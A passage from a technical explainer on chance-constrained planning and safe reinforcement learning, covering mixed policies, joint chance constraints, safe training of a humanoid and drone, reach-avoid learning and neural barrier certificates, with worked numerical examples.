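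where the subscripts refer to the policies with the highest safety probability and the lowest cost. At $\lambda_{\max}$, no policy with a safety probability below α can be optimal, because switching to the safest policy would gain more in reward than it adds in cost. The algorithm then solves the recursion for the price in the middle of the range. If the resulting policy is safe enough, it keeps the lower half of the range, and otherwise the upper half. After M rounds, the expected cost is within $\tfrac14\,2^{-M}\lambda_{\max}$ of the optimum, provided that the final policy may be random.

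### A coin toss before the start

Suppose the only two policies worth considering have the following costs and safety probabilities, and the requirement is 0.96.

| Policy | Expected cost | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0.99 |
| Cheap | 4 | 0.90 |

The two policies are equally good when 10 − 0.99λ = 4 − 0.90λ, which gives λ = 6/0.09 ≈ 66.7. The recursion returns the lower-cost policy when λ is below this value and the safer policy when λ is above it. Neither policy has a safety probability of exactly 0.96, and the same problem left most of the allowed risk unused in the second Mars plan.

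The solution is to choose between the policies at random before the run starts and then follow the chosen one to the end. If p is the probability of choosing the careful policy, then

$$0.99p+0.90(1-p)=0.96 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{0.96-0.90}{0.99-0.90}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The expected cost is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 4 = 8, compared with 10 for always being careful. Schmid and colleagues call this a mixed policy, and prove that mixing two deterministic policies is always enough. If we plot each deterministic policy by its cost and safety, choosing randomly between two of them gives a point on the straight line between them. The best trade-off is therefore either a single policy or a mix of two.

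Choosing between policies at random produces a real saving for a system that runs thousands of times. It is harder to defend for a single mission, which has a one-in-three chance of using a policy that fails ten times as often as the careful one. In the Mars example, choosing the 1% plan with probability 0.086 and the 0.016% plan otherwise would use the full 0.1% allowance but shorten the drive by only about 60 centimetres on average.

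Optimal solutions to less artificial problems can also involve random choices. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) includes a test in which a simulated robot had to reach a target within 15 steps with probability 0.60. The optimal solution chose at random between a policy that succeeds with probability 0.640 at a cost of 13.57 and one that succeeds with probability 0.517 at a cost of 10.45. The mixture costs 12.55. The paper replaces the bisection with two linear programs, which find the exact Lagrange multiplier in a finite computation. For reach-avoid problems, the flag has three values: failed, still under way and arrived.

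These probabilities are exact only for the 11 × 11 grid of positions on which the planner works. In a second test, the robot had to stay in a safe region with probability 0.90. The policy achieved this on the grid, at less than a third of the cost of the safest policy, but its success rate in 10,000 simulations with continuous positions was only 0.864. A planner that minimises cost uses all the risk it is allowed, so even a small modelling error can push the risk over the limit. The designer should therefore require a higher probability than is needed.

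### How much the exact solution saves

The 2023 paper compares the flag with Ono and colleagues' method, which applies a penalty at every unsafe step. In the first example, a robot moves at constant speed in a plane for 20 steps under strong random disturbances. Its cost at each step is its squared distance from the centre, and it must avoid a restricted area with probability 0.9. With the penalty adjusted so that both policies meet this requirement, the average cost over 150 simulated runs was 7,260 with the flag and 7,580 with the repeated penalty, a difference of about 4%.

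The gap widens when the restricted area covers the centre, where costs are lowest. For a required safety probability of 0.6, the exact method found a policy with a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the sum. For a requirement of 0.1, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. Part of the second gap arises because the sum overstates the risk of the policies it evaluates. But when Schmid and colleagues calculated the true risk of those policies, the lowest cost among those that met the requirement was still 3,330.

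Raising the penalty for failure doesn't always solve the problem either, because it still favours late failures, as in the driving problem. If two policies have the same cost, the planner can prefer the less safe one for every positive penalty.

For the fishery, Schmid and colleagues kept the repeated penalty but set its level using the true safety probability, because the problem had no solution when they used the sum. At a safety probability of 0.75, the catch was 130.13 units of fish with the exact method and 121.69 with the repeated penalty.

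### Failing on purpose

Some of these savings come from behaviour that Schmid and colleagues call "controversial". For example, suppose a courier robot must deliver a parcel with probability at least 0.9. The corridor is clear on four days out of five, when delivery costs 2, and blocked on the fifth, when a detour costs 30. Staying at the depot costs nothing but counts as a failure.

Delivering every day costs 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 on average. The best policy under the joint chance constraint costs 4.6. It delivers whenever the corridor is clear and skips half of the deliveries when it is blocked. The robot uses its entire 10% failure allowance to avoid the most expensive deliveries, not to take risky short cuts, so a customer who orders on a blocked day gets the parcel only half the time.

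The policy can also stop avoiding further violations after an accidental one. In the first robot example, a robot that has entered the restricted area keeps driving through it if that is the lowest-cost route, while the repeated charge makes it leave as quickly as possible. In the fishery, once the stock has fallen below 13 units, the optimal policy tries to catch whatever is left. Both behaviors follow from the constraint, which limits only the probability of a violation as seen from the starting state. After a violation, no action can change the fact that the run has failed.

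Schmid and colleagues conclude that the formulation suits a system that returns to the same starting state after every N steps, runs very many times, and has a constraint that no longer matters once it is broken. The last condition holds for a drone that is destroyed in a crash, but not for a robot that works among people, because bumping into one person doesn't make it acceptable to bump into another.

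### Possible repairs

One option is to limit the probability of an unsafe state separately at each step. The system then has a reason to return to the safe region after a violation, since every further unsafe step counts against that step's limit. However, such limits barely constrain the risk of the whole run unless they are very tight. To guarantee a risk of at most 10% over 100 steps, each limit would have to be 0.1%. This is stricter than a limit on the sum of the probabilities, because allowance left unused at a safe step can't be moved to a dangerous one. Per-step limits also wouldn't stop the courier from skipping deliveries on blocked days. They apply to the average over clear and blocked days, so a 10% limit would still let it skip half of the deliveries on blocked days.

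A charge for each unsafe step also encourages policies that leave the unsafe region, but it can have side effects. In the fishery, it led to a policy that protected the stock until near the end and then let it collapse, when few steps remained to be charged. The designer can add a small charge for each unsafe step to the ordinary costs and keep the flag for the joint constraint. The required probability then still holds exactly, but the size of the charge is an invented number, like D. A single charge for failing might not change the policy at all. If the courier were charged 20 for each missed delivery, bisection would lower the price from 30 to 10 and produce the same policy.

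A third possibility is to require, at every state the system reaches, that the probability of staying safe for the rest of the run (or, for the courier, of delivering) be at least α. The courier would then have to deliver with probability at least 0.9 on blocked days as well. If it also skipped one delivery in ten on clear days, its average cost would be 6.84. The rule would also exclude the earlier mixture, because once the coin toss has selected the lower-cost policy, the probability of staying safe is 0.90, below the required 0.96.

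But the renewed constraint can be impossible to meet. In the heating problem, random disturbances can always bring an unheated room so close to the lower limit that no policy can achieve a safety probability of 0.97. The designer would need a fallback rule, such as following the maximally safe policy whenever the requirement cannot be met. The designer would also need a separate rule to bring the system back into K after a violation, because the probability of being safe at every remaining step is zero while the system is outside K.

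*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) instead changes which costs the planner minimises. At the end of each run, the planner decides whether to count it. A counted run's cost enters the objective, and its probability counts towards α if the run was safe. Failed runs are never counted, so a low-cost failure no longer lowers the objective. The planner may also leave out a safe run with a very high cost. Without this option, it could lower the objective by making high-cost runs fail, the same flaw as averaging cost over successful runs in the driving problem.

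They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps with probability 0.6. The cost measured how fast the robot drove. The table gives the average cost over 1,000 runs, first for the standard method and then for the new one.

| Layout | All runs | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 / 12.53 | 0.96 / 6.85 | 16.38 / 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 9.46 / 11.39 | 0.68 / 6.75 | 16.23 / 14.31 |
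| Zigzag | 8.47 / 10.16 | 0.72 / 6.83 | 13.30 / 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 / 5.93 | 0.73 / 4.10 | 9.21 / 7.04 |

Under the standard method, failed runs cost almost nothing because most of them stay near the start. When Schmid and colleagues lowered the required probability in the layout with the slit, the cost of successful runs didn't fall, and the robot just gave up more often. With the new method, failures result from attempts at a short but risky route, which lowers the cost of the runs that succeed.

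In return, the average cost of all runs rises by up to 27%, which matters if someone pays for the energy used on failed runs. The planner must also keep track of the cost so far, which multiplied the number of states by 225 in these tests. Two plans can also tie on the objective. The courier's objective is 4.6 whether or not it delivers on blocked days, because half of the runs on those days don't count. If it breaks the tie in favour of safety, it delivers every day at a true average cost of 7.6. Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ties in their longer simulations.

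If anything, this method makes a system less careful after a violation, because the cost of a failed run, the only remaining restraint, no longer matters. To address this, the designer can prescribe what the system does when the flag is 0, for example to return to the safe region by the quickest route and then stay there with the highest possible probability. This leaves the safety probability of any policy unchanged, because that probability depends only on actions taken while the flag is 1. Failed runs then cost more, and once the recursion includes that cost in $J_t(s,0)$, deliberate failure also becomes less attractive. But prescribing what happens after a failure can't help when the failure is a crash that ends the run, and it wouldn't make the courier leave the depot.

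## Training a humanoid and a drone to stay within safety limits

All the planners so far calculate with a model of how the system moves. That is impractical for a walking humanoid, which has too many moving parts for a grid. Engineers usually train controllers for such robots by reinforcement learning, where a program improves a policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie, a small drone, with a limit δ on the probability that a run contains any safety violation.

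The humanoid learns three skills, each with its own neural network and safe region. The drone flies to a hover target that changes every five seconds, among obstacles that move at random or head straight for the drone. Every run lasts ten seconds. The humanoid's policy acts 50 times per second and the drone's acts 100 times, so a run is 500 steps for the humanoid and 1,000 for the drone.

| Task | Safe region | Steps | δ |
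|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | base at least 0.67 m high, sideways tilt up to 20°, forward tilt up to 29°, centre of pressure within the area the feet support | 500 | 0.1 |
| Squatting | base at least 0.4 m high | 500 | 0.1 |
| Crawling | base and head at most 0.2 m high | 500 | 0.1 |
| Drone flight | at least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | 1,000 | 0.05 |

### Improving a probability without a model

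Suppose the policy is a network with parameters θ that gives each action a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. We want to know how the probability of an acceptable run changes when θ changes slightly. The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy factors and transition factors, and its gradient equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy terms in that sum depend on θ. Therefore

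$$\nabla J_G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}_G(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The formula no longer contains the transition probabilities, so the program only needs sample runs. For each run, it computes the change in θ that would make the actions taken more likely, multiplies that change by 1 if the run succeeded and by 0 if it failed, and then averages the results over all runs. This method is called policy gradient. Mestres and colleagues prove the formula for any bounded function of the trajectory, including indicators and sums of costs.

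For example, suppose a robot picks gait A with probability θ and gait B otherwise, and the gaits succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. The overall probability of success is 0.9θ + 0.6(1 − θ), which has slope 0.3. At θ = 0.5, the gradient of the log-probability of picking the gait is 2 for A and −2 for B. Successful runs with A make up 45% of all runs and successful runs with B make up 30%, so the average gradient, counting failed runs as zero, is 0.45 × 2 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.3, which matches the slope. The program can estimate this average from sampled runs without being given either success rate.

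### Why the signal is weak

The formula is exact on average, but a batch of runs may contain almost no information. For example, if an untrained humanoid is inside the safe region at each step with probability 0.98, independently of the other steps, it completes 500 safe steps about once in 24,000 runs. About 85% of batches of 4,096 runs then contain no success, so every weight in those batches is 0 and the estimated gradient is zero.

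A batch in which every run succeeds also gives no evidence about which actions are safer, because every weight is 1. The gradient estimate is then pure noise. Subtracting a constant close to 1 from every weight removes most of the noise and leaves the true gradient unchanged, but the program still learns nothing until a run fails. If one run in 10,000 fails, two thirds of the batches contain no failures.

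The indicator also gives all 500 actions in a run the same weight. If the robot walks well for nine seconds and then stumbles, the good steps count as part of a failure. Penalizing each unsafe step is more informative, because the program can judge each action by just the penalties that follow it. The total penalty also reflects small improvements. If the untrained humanoid's chance of being safe at each step rises from 0.98 to 0.981, the average number of unsafe steps falls from 10 to 9.5, while the probability of a fully safe run rises only from 0.00004 to 0.00007.

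Mestres and colleagues found that the direct indicator tended to stall learning, "possibly due to its sparse nature", and trained both robots on a cumulative cost instead. They didn't separately test whether sparsity was the cause.

### A budget for each step

The substitute cost comes with a guarantee. A run has N + 1 states, from $s_0$ to $s_N$. Let each state have the cost

$$c(s) = \mathbf{1}_{K^c}(s) - \frac{\delta}{N+1},$$

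so an unsafe state costs almost 1 and a safe state earns a tiny credit. Over a whole run the credits add up to δ. If the average total cost is at most zero, the average number of unsafe states is at most δ, and by the union bound the probability of any unsafe state is also at most δ. The policy is therefore safe throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 500 steps and δ = 0.05, the budget is 0.0001 violations per step. The settings in the experiments give 0.0002 for the humanoid and 0.00005 for the drone. These budgets are averages over the run, so a policy may take more risk at one step if it takes less at others. Paternain and colleagues proved this result in 2023 for undiscounted costs.

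The converse fails because a lasting failure counts once for every step it lasts, as in the fishery. Suppose a humanoid falls in 3% of its runs and spends 100 steps on the floor each time. Its safety probability is 0.97, better than the required 0.95, but its average number of unsafe steps is 3, sixty times the budget. If each failure lasts 25 steps, or half a second, a policy meets the budget only if it fails in at most one run in 500. The drone has a similar problem because its runs end only on contact, so hovering inside the 0.1-metre margin for half a second counts as 50 violations.

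In practice, Mestres and colleagues vary the credit with distance. A safe state gets a credit of $\frac{\delta}{N+1}(1-e^{-d(s)})$, where d(s) measures how far the system is from danger. For a drone far from the arena's edge, d is six times the smallest clearance in metres it would have from any obstacle over the next half second at constant speed. A predicted clearance of 0.5 metres gets 95% of the full credit, and 0.1 metres gets 45%. The cost is never lower than in the plain version, so the guarantee still holds. Varying the credit gives the program some information about near misses, but not much, because even full credit at every step adds up to only δ over a run.

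### The price of discounting

The experiments multiply a cost at step t by $\gamma^t$ with γ = 0.99, because discounting worked better in training. This weakens the guarantee, since a late violation now counts for less than an early one. Mestres and colleagues show that the safety probability is then at least

$$1-\delta\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma^{-t}.$$

For 500 steps and δ = 0.05, the bound works out as follows.

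| Discount factor γ | Guaranteed safety probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 |
| 0.999 | 0.935 |
| 0.995 | 0.776 |
| 0.99 | none |

At γ = 0.99, the formula limits the humanoid's failure probability to about 3 and the drone's to about 115. Since a probability can't exceed 1, neither limit is informative. With the plain cost, a humanoid that is unsafe at the last step of every run has a discounted violation count of 0.0066, which is within the discounted budget of 0.0199. A policy that never completes a safe run would therefore pass, so the lost guarantee is not an artefact of the proof.

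Dividing the budget by κ restores the guarantee, but the humanoid would then be allowed only about 7 violations per million steps and the drone 2 per hundred million, which would make training much harder.

The training program averages costs over segments of 24 or 32 steps instead of computing this discounted total exactly. These segments may begin partway through a run, so late violations probably have more influence than the formula suggests. But the theorem doesn't cover that average.

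### Correcting each update

The underlying training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much the policy changes in one update. Mestres and colleagues add a correction called robust safe gradient flow. Let g(θ) be the average total safety cost, which should be at most zero, and let ξ be a proposed direction of change in the parameters. The program accepts ξ only if

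$$\alpha\, g(\theta) + \nabla g(\theta)\cdot \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi\rVert^2 \le 0,$$

where α and β are positive constants. If g is well below zero, the policy has room to spare, and small changes in any direction pass. As g approaches zero, the second term has to be negative, so the change must reduce the safety cost. If g is above zero, the change must reduce the cost by more. The program keeps any PPO update that passes and replaces any other with the nearest one that does.

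Under ideal conditions, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it throughout training. The method also needs no penalty for violations, unlike the planners that required choosing D or searching for λ.

Mestres and colleagues report violation rates and rewards as training curves averaged over five runs. In walking, their method ended with a reward close to plain PPO's and had substantially fewer runs with a violation. In squatting and crawling, it stayed within the height limits, while plain PPO did not. But plain PPO is a weak baseline because it had no safety cost in these tasks.

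The squatting task included stronger baselines. Constrained policy optimisation, an older method that builds an expected-cost limit into every update, did worse than the new method on both safety and reward. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training, earned a similar reward but was less safe. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as the new method when the penalty was right. The new method's main advantage is therefore that nobody has to find the right penalty, which varies a lot between tasks. On the drone task, PPO already included penalties but still gave up safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

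To prepare the policies for the real machines, they varied friction, disturbances and sensor errors in the simulation. They then ran the policies on the hardware without further training. The real drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. This is encouraging, but they don't report how many trials they ran or how many failed, so the hardware tests don't establish a safety probability. If the drone completed 59 independent ten-second flights without a violation, about ten minutes of flying, one could conclude with 95% confidence that its safety probability was at least 0.95 under those conditions.

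### How far the theory covers the training

Mestres and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the safety cost stays close to or below its limit during training even when the program estimates everything from sample runs. They acknowledge that the experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions on the number of runs and the size of the updates.

The number of runs required per update grows with the number of network parameters, and the squatting network has more than 160,000. Even if no component of the gradient estimate exceeds 1, keeping the sampling error below 0.1 with 99% confidence would take about 590 million runs for each update, which is roughly the number of individual steps in the whole squatting experiment.

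With the humanoid's settings, the theorem also guarantees only that an initial violation shrinks by 1 part in 100,000 per update, or about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates. The real policy improved far more, so the theorem doesn't explain its success. The estimates also contain systematic errors of unknown size, for example from the learned network that predicts future costs. Finally, the theorem applies only while the limit stays fixed, but in the crawling task the height limit tightened from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training.

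Limits on expected cost are common in this field. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) enforces such a limit throughout learning by checking each policy against many sampled models of the dynamics. Two other recent methods are designed to learn the probability of success, or a lower bound on it, rather than expected cost.

### Learning a lower bound on success

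Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, look for the lowest-cost policy that reaches a target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least p. There is no fixed horizon. Their algorithm, RAPCPO, learns a function b that, after rescaling, equals 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states. Everywhere else it satisfies

$$b(s)=\max\big\{-m(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b(s')]\big\},$$

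where s′ is the next state and m(s) is a positive function that the designer chooses. They prove that whenever b(s) is positive, the reach-avoid probability from s is at least b(s).

The bound can be quite low because the function subtracts failures instead of leaving them out. If the next step leads to the target with probability 0.8 and to an unsafe state with probability 0.2, then with γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.99 × (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 0.59. Discounting also lowers the bound on long journeys, so a robot that is certain to arrive after exactly 100 steps gets a bound of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

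RAPCPO corrects for this by dividing b by the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. For the 100-step journey, this gives the correct value, 1. But the program must estimate that average from its own runs, and if the estimate is too low, the corrected probability is too high. Pan and colleagues say that the corrected number is not a certified bound. They use it to guide training, so the finished policy has no proven probability of success.

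Their experiments provide the best evidence here that sparse signals are a problem. They compared b with a function that is 1 in the target, 0 in unsafe states, and the discounted average of the next values elsewhere. This simpler function is also a lower bound, but it provides no signal until a run reaches the target, while a suitable m(s) gives b a signal before then. Both versions used the correction and the same amount of training in simulation.

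| Task | Share of runs reaching the target, simple function | With b |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Point robot | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The hopper's result also shows that p does not precisely control the success rate. Pan and colleagues set p to 0.5, but the hopper succeeded in 94% of runs. This is probably because, when the gradients for cost and success conflict, the program removes the conflicting parts and keeps improving both, even after the probability of success passes p. The exact planner for a joint chance constraint would instead have used all the permitted risk to reduce the cost. Any p from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high success rate at moderate cost. With p = 0 the hopper barely moved, and above 0.8 the cost rose sharply for little gain.

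### Using the equations of motion

If engineers know the equations of motion, they can use them to check the learned probability. Hoshino and Nakahira do this for a fixed horizon in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026). They express the reach-avoid probability as an expected reward, as in the driving problem, and add the remaining time to the state. A run earns at most one reward, so they can set γ = 1 and avoid the losses from discounting.

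Their first test is a point x that moves at a speed u between −1 and 1 with random disturbances. It has to reach x = 2 within two seconds. The best policy is always u = 1, and from x = 0 it succeeds with probability 0.63. If τ is the remaining time, the probability of success v(τ, x) satisfies

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial \tau} = u\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x} + \frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2}.$$

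One can therefore train a network to represent v by penalising any difference between the two sides of the equation at randomly chosen points, along with errors at the boundaries. But any constant satisfies the equation, so a network can achieve a small error by being nearly constant almost everywhere, which makes it useless for choosing actions.

Hoshino and Nakahira trained each method ten times from different random starts. Training on the equation alone failed six times, although the errors in the equation were no larger in those runs than in the successful ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning found a good policy all ten times but estimated the probability less accurately. Their combined method starts with trial runs and gradually shifts the weight to the equation. It found a good policy every time and matched the accuracy of the successful equation-only runs.

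The harder test is a simulated car that has to enter a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. The state has eight dimensions, including the remaining time. Sparse signals were again a problem because most early runs ended without reaching the target. Hoshino and Nakahira therefore started the car close to the desired drift and widened the range of starting states as its performance improved.

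In simulated runs, the mean squared error between predicted probabilities and actual success rates was 0.0657 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0586 for the combined method. The square roots are about 0.26 and 0.24, so a typical prediction was off by about a quarter of the probability scale. The combined method improved accuracy most in states that the car had rarely visited. With errors this large, a prediction of 0.95 can't support a claim that the car is safe. The method was also not tested on hardware, and if the equations are wrong, the penalty pushes the predictions toward the wrong probabilities.

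### Why a fixed horizon helps a learner

RAPCPO has no deadline, while the other two methods judge a run after a fixed number of steps. Yang and colleagues proved that, for objectives in linear temporal logic, a learning algorithm can offer a general guarantee if and only if the objective has a fixed horizon. This guarantee requires the algorithm to find a policy within ε of the best in every environment with finitely many states and actions, for any tolerance ε and any required confidence. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, and the inverse of the permitted chance of error.

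The negative half rests on the earlier example of two actions that differ only in a transition of tiny probability p. With probability $(1-p)^n$, the learner never sees this transition in n samples and has to guess, and no way of guessing is right more than half the time in both possible environments. To keep the chance of error below η, it needs

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^n \le \eta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(2\eta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

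For 95% confidence, this is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Because p is unknown to the learner and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough. When Yang and colleagues lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, existing algorithms likewise needed many more samples.

A fixed horizon removes the problem because a transition too rare to find by sampling is unlikely to occur within N steps. If its probability at each step is p, it occurs within N steps with probability at most Np. With N = 500 and a tolerance of 0.01, the learner can ignore any transition with p below one in 50,000. About 115,000 samples are then enough for 95% confidence in this example, however small p is. For the general case, Yang and colleagues add the necessary memory to the state, turn the objective into a reward over a fixed number of steps, and apply an existing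 algorithm with a known sample bound.

A general guarantee is therefore possible for "stay safe for 500 steps", but not for "always stay safe" or "eventually arrive". There are ways around the negative result, but each has a drawback. One requires the designer to know a minimum transition probability, such as one in a thousand, so that the learner can rule out rarer transitions. Alternatively, an algorithm can return its best result when time runs out, but with no guaranteed level of accuracy. Yang and colleagues conjecture that discounted versions of these objectives are also learnable, but a discounted objective can favour a different policy, as the driving example showed.

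The theorem's positive result covers finite sets of states and actions, and its sample bound grows with their number. The humanoid's joint angles and motor commands vary continuously, so a fixed horizon doesn't make its training provably reliable. A guarantee for a particular trained network has to come from enough test runs or from a proof about that network.

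## Proving a bound for a neural network controller

A proof can cover a whole region of starting states, while test runs cover only the ones someone tries. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy together with a second neural network, the certificate, which assigns a number to every state. If these numbers satisfy four inequalities, the policy's reach-avoid probability is at least p from every state in the starting region, with no deadline for reaching the target.

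The method was tested on three simulated tasks, each with a two-dimensional state. In the first, a controller with limited force has to push a point towards the origin. In the second, it has to bring a pendulum close to a fixed position despite random disturbances. In the third, an agent has to get from the edge of a square to its centre while avoiding two obstacles.

| Task | Proved probability | Simpler method |
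|---|---|---|
| Point | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Two obstacles | 90.4% | no proof |

The simpler method trains the certificate only to prove arrival, then computes a safety bound from the finished network. Training for arrival and safety together gives clearly better bounds. Žikelić and colleagues set a limit of three hours per run but don't report how long each task took.

### The simplest certificate

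The idea is easiest to follow for pure safety over N steps. Fix the policy, and suppose we can find a function B of the state with four properties:

- B(s) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- B(s) ≤ η at every starting state.
- B(s) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B rises by at most c in one step, so $\mathbb{E}[B(s')] \le B(s) + c$.

Let $W_k(s)$ be the probability that a run starting from s is unsafe now or at any of the next k steps. With k = 0 this is 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so $W_0 \le B$. Now suppose that $W_k \le B + ck$ for some k. At a safe state, the recursion from the heating problem gives

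$$W_{k+1}(s) = \mathbb{E}[W_k(s')] \le \mathbb{E}[B(s')] + ck \le B(s) + c(k+1).$$

At an unsafe state, $W_{k+1}$ is 1 and B is at least 1, so the inequality holds there too. By induction, the probability of an unsafe state within N steps is at most

$$\eta + cN.$$

With η = 0.01, c = 0.0002 and N = 100, the bound is 0.03. Chen, Li and Yin (2025) prove a more general version this way in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*. Older proofs instead show that B plus c times the number of remaining steps is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

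One system with these numbers has a position x that changes at each step to 0.9x plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.0002. The position starts within 0.1 of zero and is unsafe at a distance of 1 or more from zero. Choosing B = x² gives η = 0.01. The expected next value of B is 0.81x² + 0.0002, which exceeds x² by at most 0.0002, so one line of algebra proves the bound without a grid.

But 0.03 is a huge overestimate. In the long run x has a standard deviation of only 0.032, so an unsafe state is about 30 standard deviations away. Choosing B = x⁴ instead of x² lowers η to 0.0001 and c to about 0.0000008, which gives a bound of 0.00018. The bound also grows with the horizon. With B = x², it reaches 1 after 4,950 steps and is then useless. If c were 0, the same bound would hold for any horizon, but Gaussian noise rules this out, as it did for the two rooms.

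Each step shrinks x² by 19% before the noise adds 0.0002, so the average of x² settles near 0.001. Late in the run, the probability of being unsafe at any one step is therefore at most about 0.001, but this limit doesn't apply to the run as a whole. The induction can't use the shrinkage freely because $W_k$ stays at 1 at unsafe states, however many steps remain. Under the standard conditions, allowing for the shrinkage improves the bound only from 0.03 to 0.0296. Chen and colleagues argue that the requirement at unsafe states makes the bounds more cautious than necessary, and propose weaker conditions that give tighter ones.

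### Adding a target

A reach-avoid certificate also has to prove that the run arrives. Žikelić and colleagues use a function U with these properties:

1. U(s) ≥ 0 everywhere.
2. U(s) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
3. U(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. For some ε > 0, $\mathbb{E}[U(s')] \le U(s) - \varepsilon$ at every state outside the target where U(s) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

If p = 0.9, the level in the third condition is 10. We stop the run as soon as it reaches the target or a state where U is at least 10. U falls on average until then, so its average value at the stopping point is at most 1. If the run reaches level 10 with probability q, that average is at least 10q, because U is never negative. Therefore q is at most 0.1. U is at least 10 in every unsafe state, so the run enters one before reaching the target with probability at most 0.1.

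The argument needs all four conditions. Without the first, U could jump from 1 to 10 with probability 0.9 and to −100 otherwise, so it would decrease on average even though the run would usually fail. If U started at 5 instead of 1, the argument would give only q ≤ 0.5. Without the third condition, U could be low inside an obstacle, and a policy that drives into it would pass. With ε = 0, a robot that never moves would satisfy all the conditions but never reach the target.

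The fourth condition does not apply where U is above 10, because the proof already counts any run that reaches those states as a failure. This gives the network some freedom close to obstacles. The method can't prove p = 1 if there are unsafe states, since the level would have to be infinite.

There is no horizon in the certificate, but the strict decrease implies one. Each step before the run stops uses up at least ε of U on average, and U starts at no more than 1, so the run takes at most 1/ε steps on average. The probability that it takes longer than N steps is then at most 1/(εN), and the run arrives safely within N steps with probability at least

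$$p - \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}.$$

For p = 0.93, ε = 0.01 and N = 1,000, this is 0.83.

### The learn-and-check loop

Nobody has to think of a suitable U by hand. After some ordinary reinforcement learning to get a reasonable policy, the program of Žikelić and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Train the certificate and the policy to reduce violations of the inequalities at a finite list of states.
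2. Check the inequalities over the entire state space.
3. If a check fails, add the states where it failed to the list.
4. Make the grid finer and train again.

The loop ends when every check passes or time runs out. If time runs out, the program returns "Unknown". Only the check has to be rigorous, so training can use a rough estimate of the average next value of U, taken from a few random samples.

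The first condition holds automatically, because the last layer of the certificate can output only positive numbers. For the second and third, the program divides the state space into cells and uses interval arithmetic. It feeds the range of states in a cell through the network layer by layer, which gives lower and upper bounds on U for the whole cell.

The fourth condition is harder because it involves an average over the noise, and the next state depends on the policy. The program splits the noise into intervals, multiplies the highest possible U in each interval by the interval's probability, and adds up the results. This gives an upper limit on the average, but only for one state at a time. To cover the states between grid points, the program requires an extra margin at each grid point $\tilde s$:

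$$\mathbb{E}[U(s')] < U(\tilde s) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_U\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. The three constants L are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, in that order. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input.

If the state moves by τ, the policy's action changes by at most $L_\pi\tau$, and the next state by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The value of U then changes by at most $L_U L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$ at the next state and at most $L_U\tau$ at the present state. The margin is the sum of these two bounds, τK.

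The check requires the exact equations of motion, a limit on how steeply they vary, and the full distribution of the noise, which must either be bounded or consist of independent components. The policy must be a fixed function of the state. If a real pendulum has more friction than the equation assumes, the proof doesn't apply to it.

Proving a higher probability also requires a finer grid. In the first task, the starting region is 1.15 away from the nearest unsafe state (adding the distances in the two coordinates). Over that distance U must rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p), so $L_U$ is at least 7.8 for p = 0.9 and 86 for p = 0.99. At a starting state, U is at most 1 and can't fall below 0, so the margin τK must be less than 1. If the other constants stay the same, going from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks the largest allowed spacing by a factor of about 11, so a two-dimensional grid needs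 about 120 times as many points. To limit this, the training penalises large Lipschitz constants in both networks.

### A bound from one side

A certificate is a cautious estimate of the value function. Define

$$h(s) = 1 - (1-p)\,U(s).$$

Then h is at least p at every starting state, at most 0 at unsafe states, and never above 1. It also rises on average until the run stops, so its average at the end is at least $h(s_0)$. At the end, h is at most 1 if the run has reached the target and at most 0 if it has failed. The average is therefore no higher than the probability of success, $V(s_0)$, and

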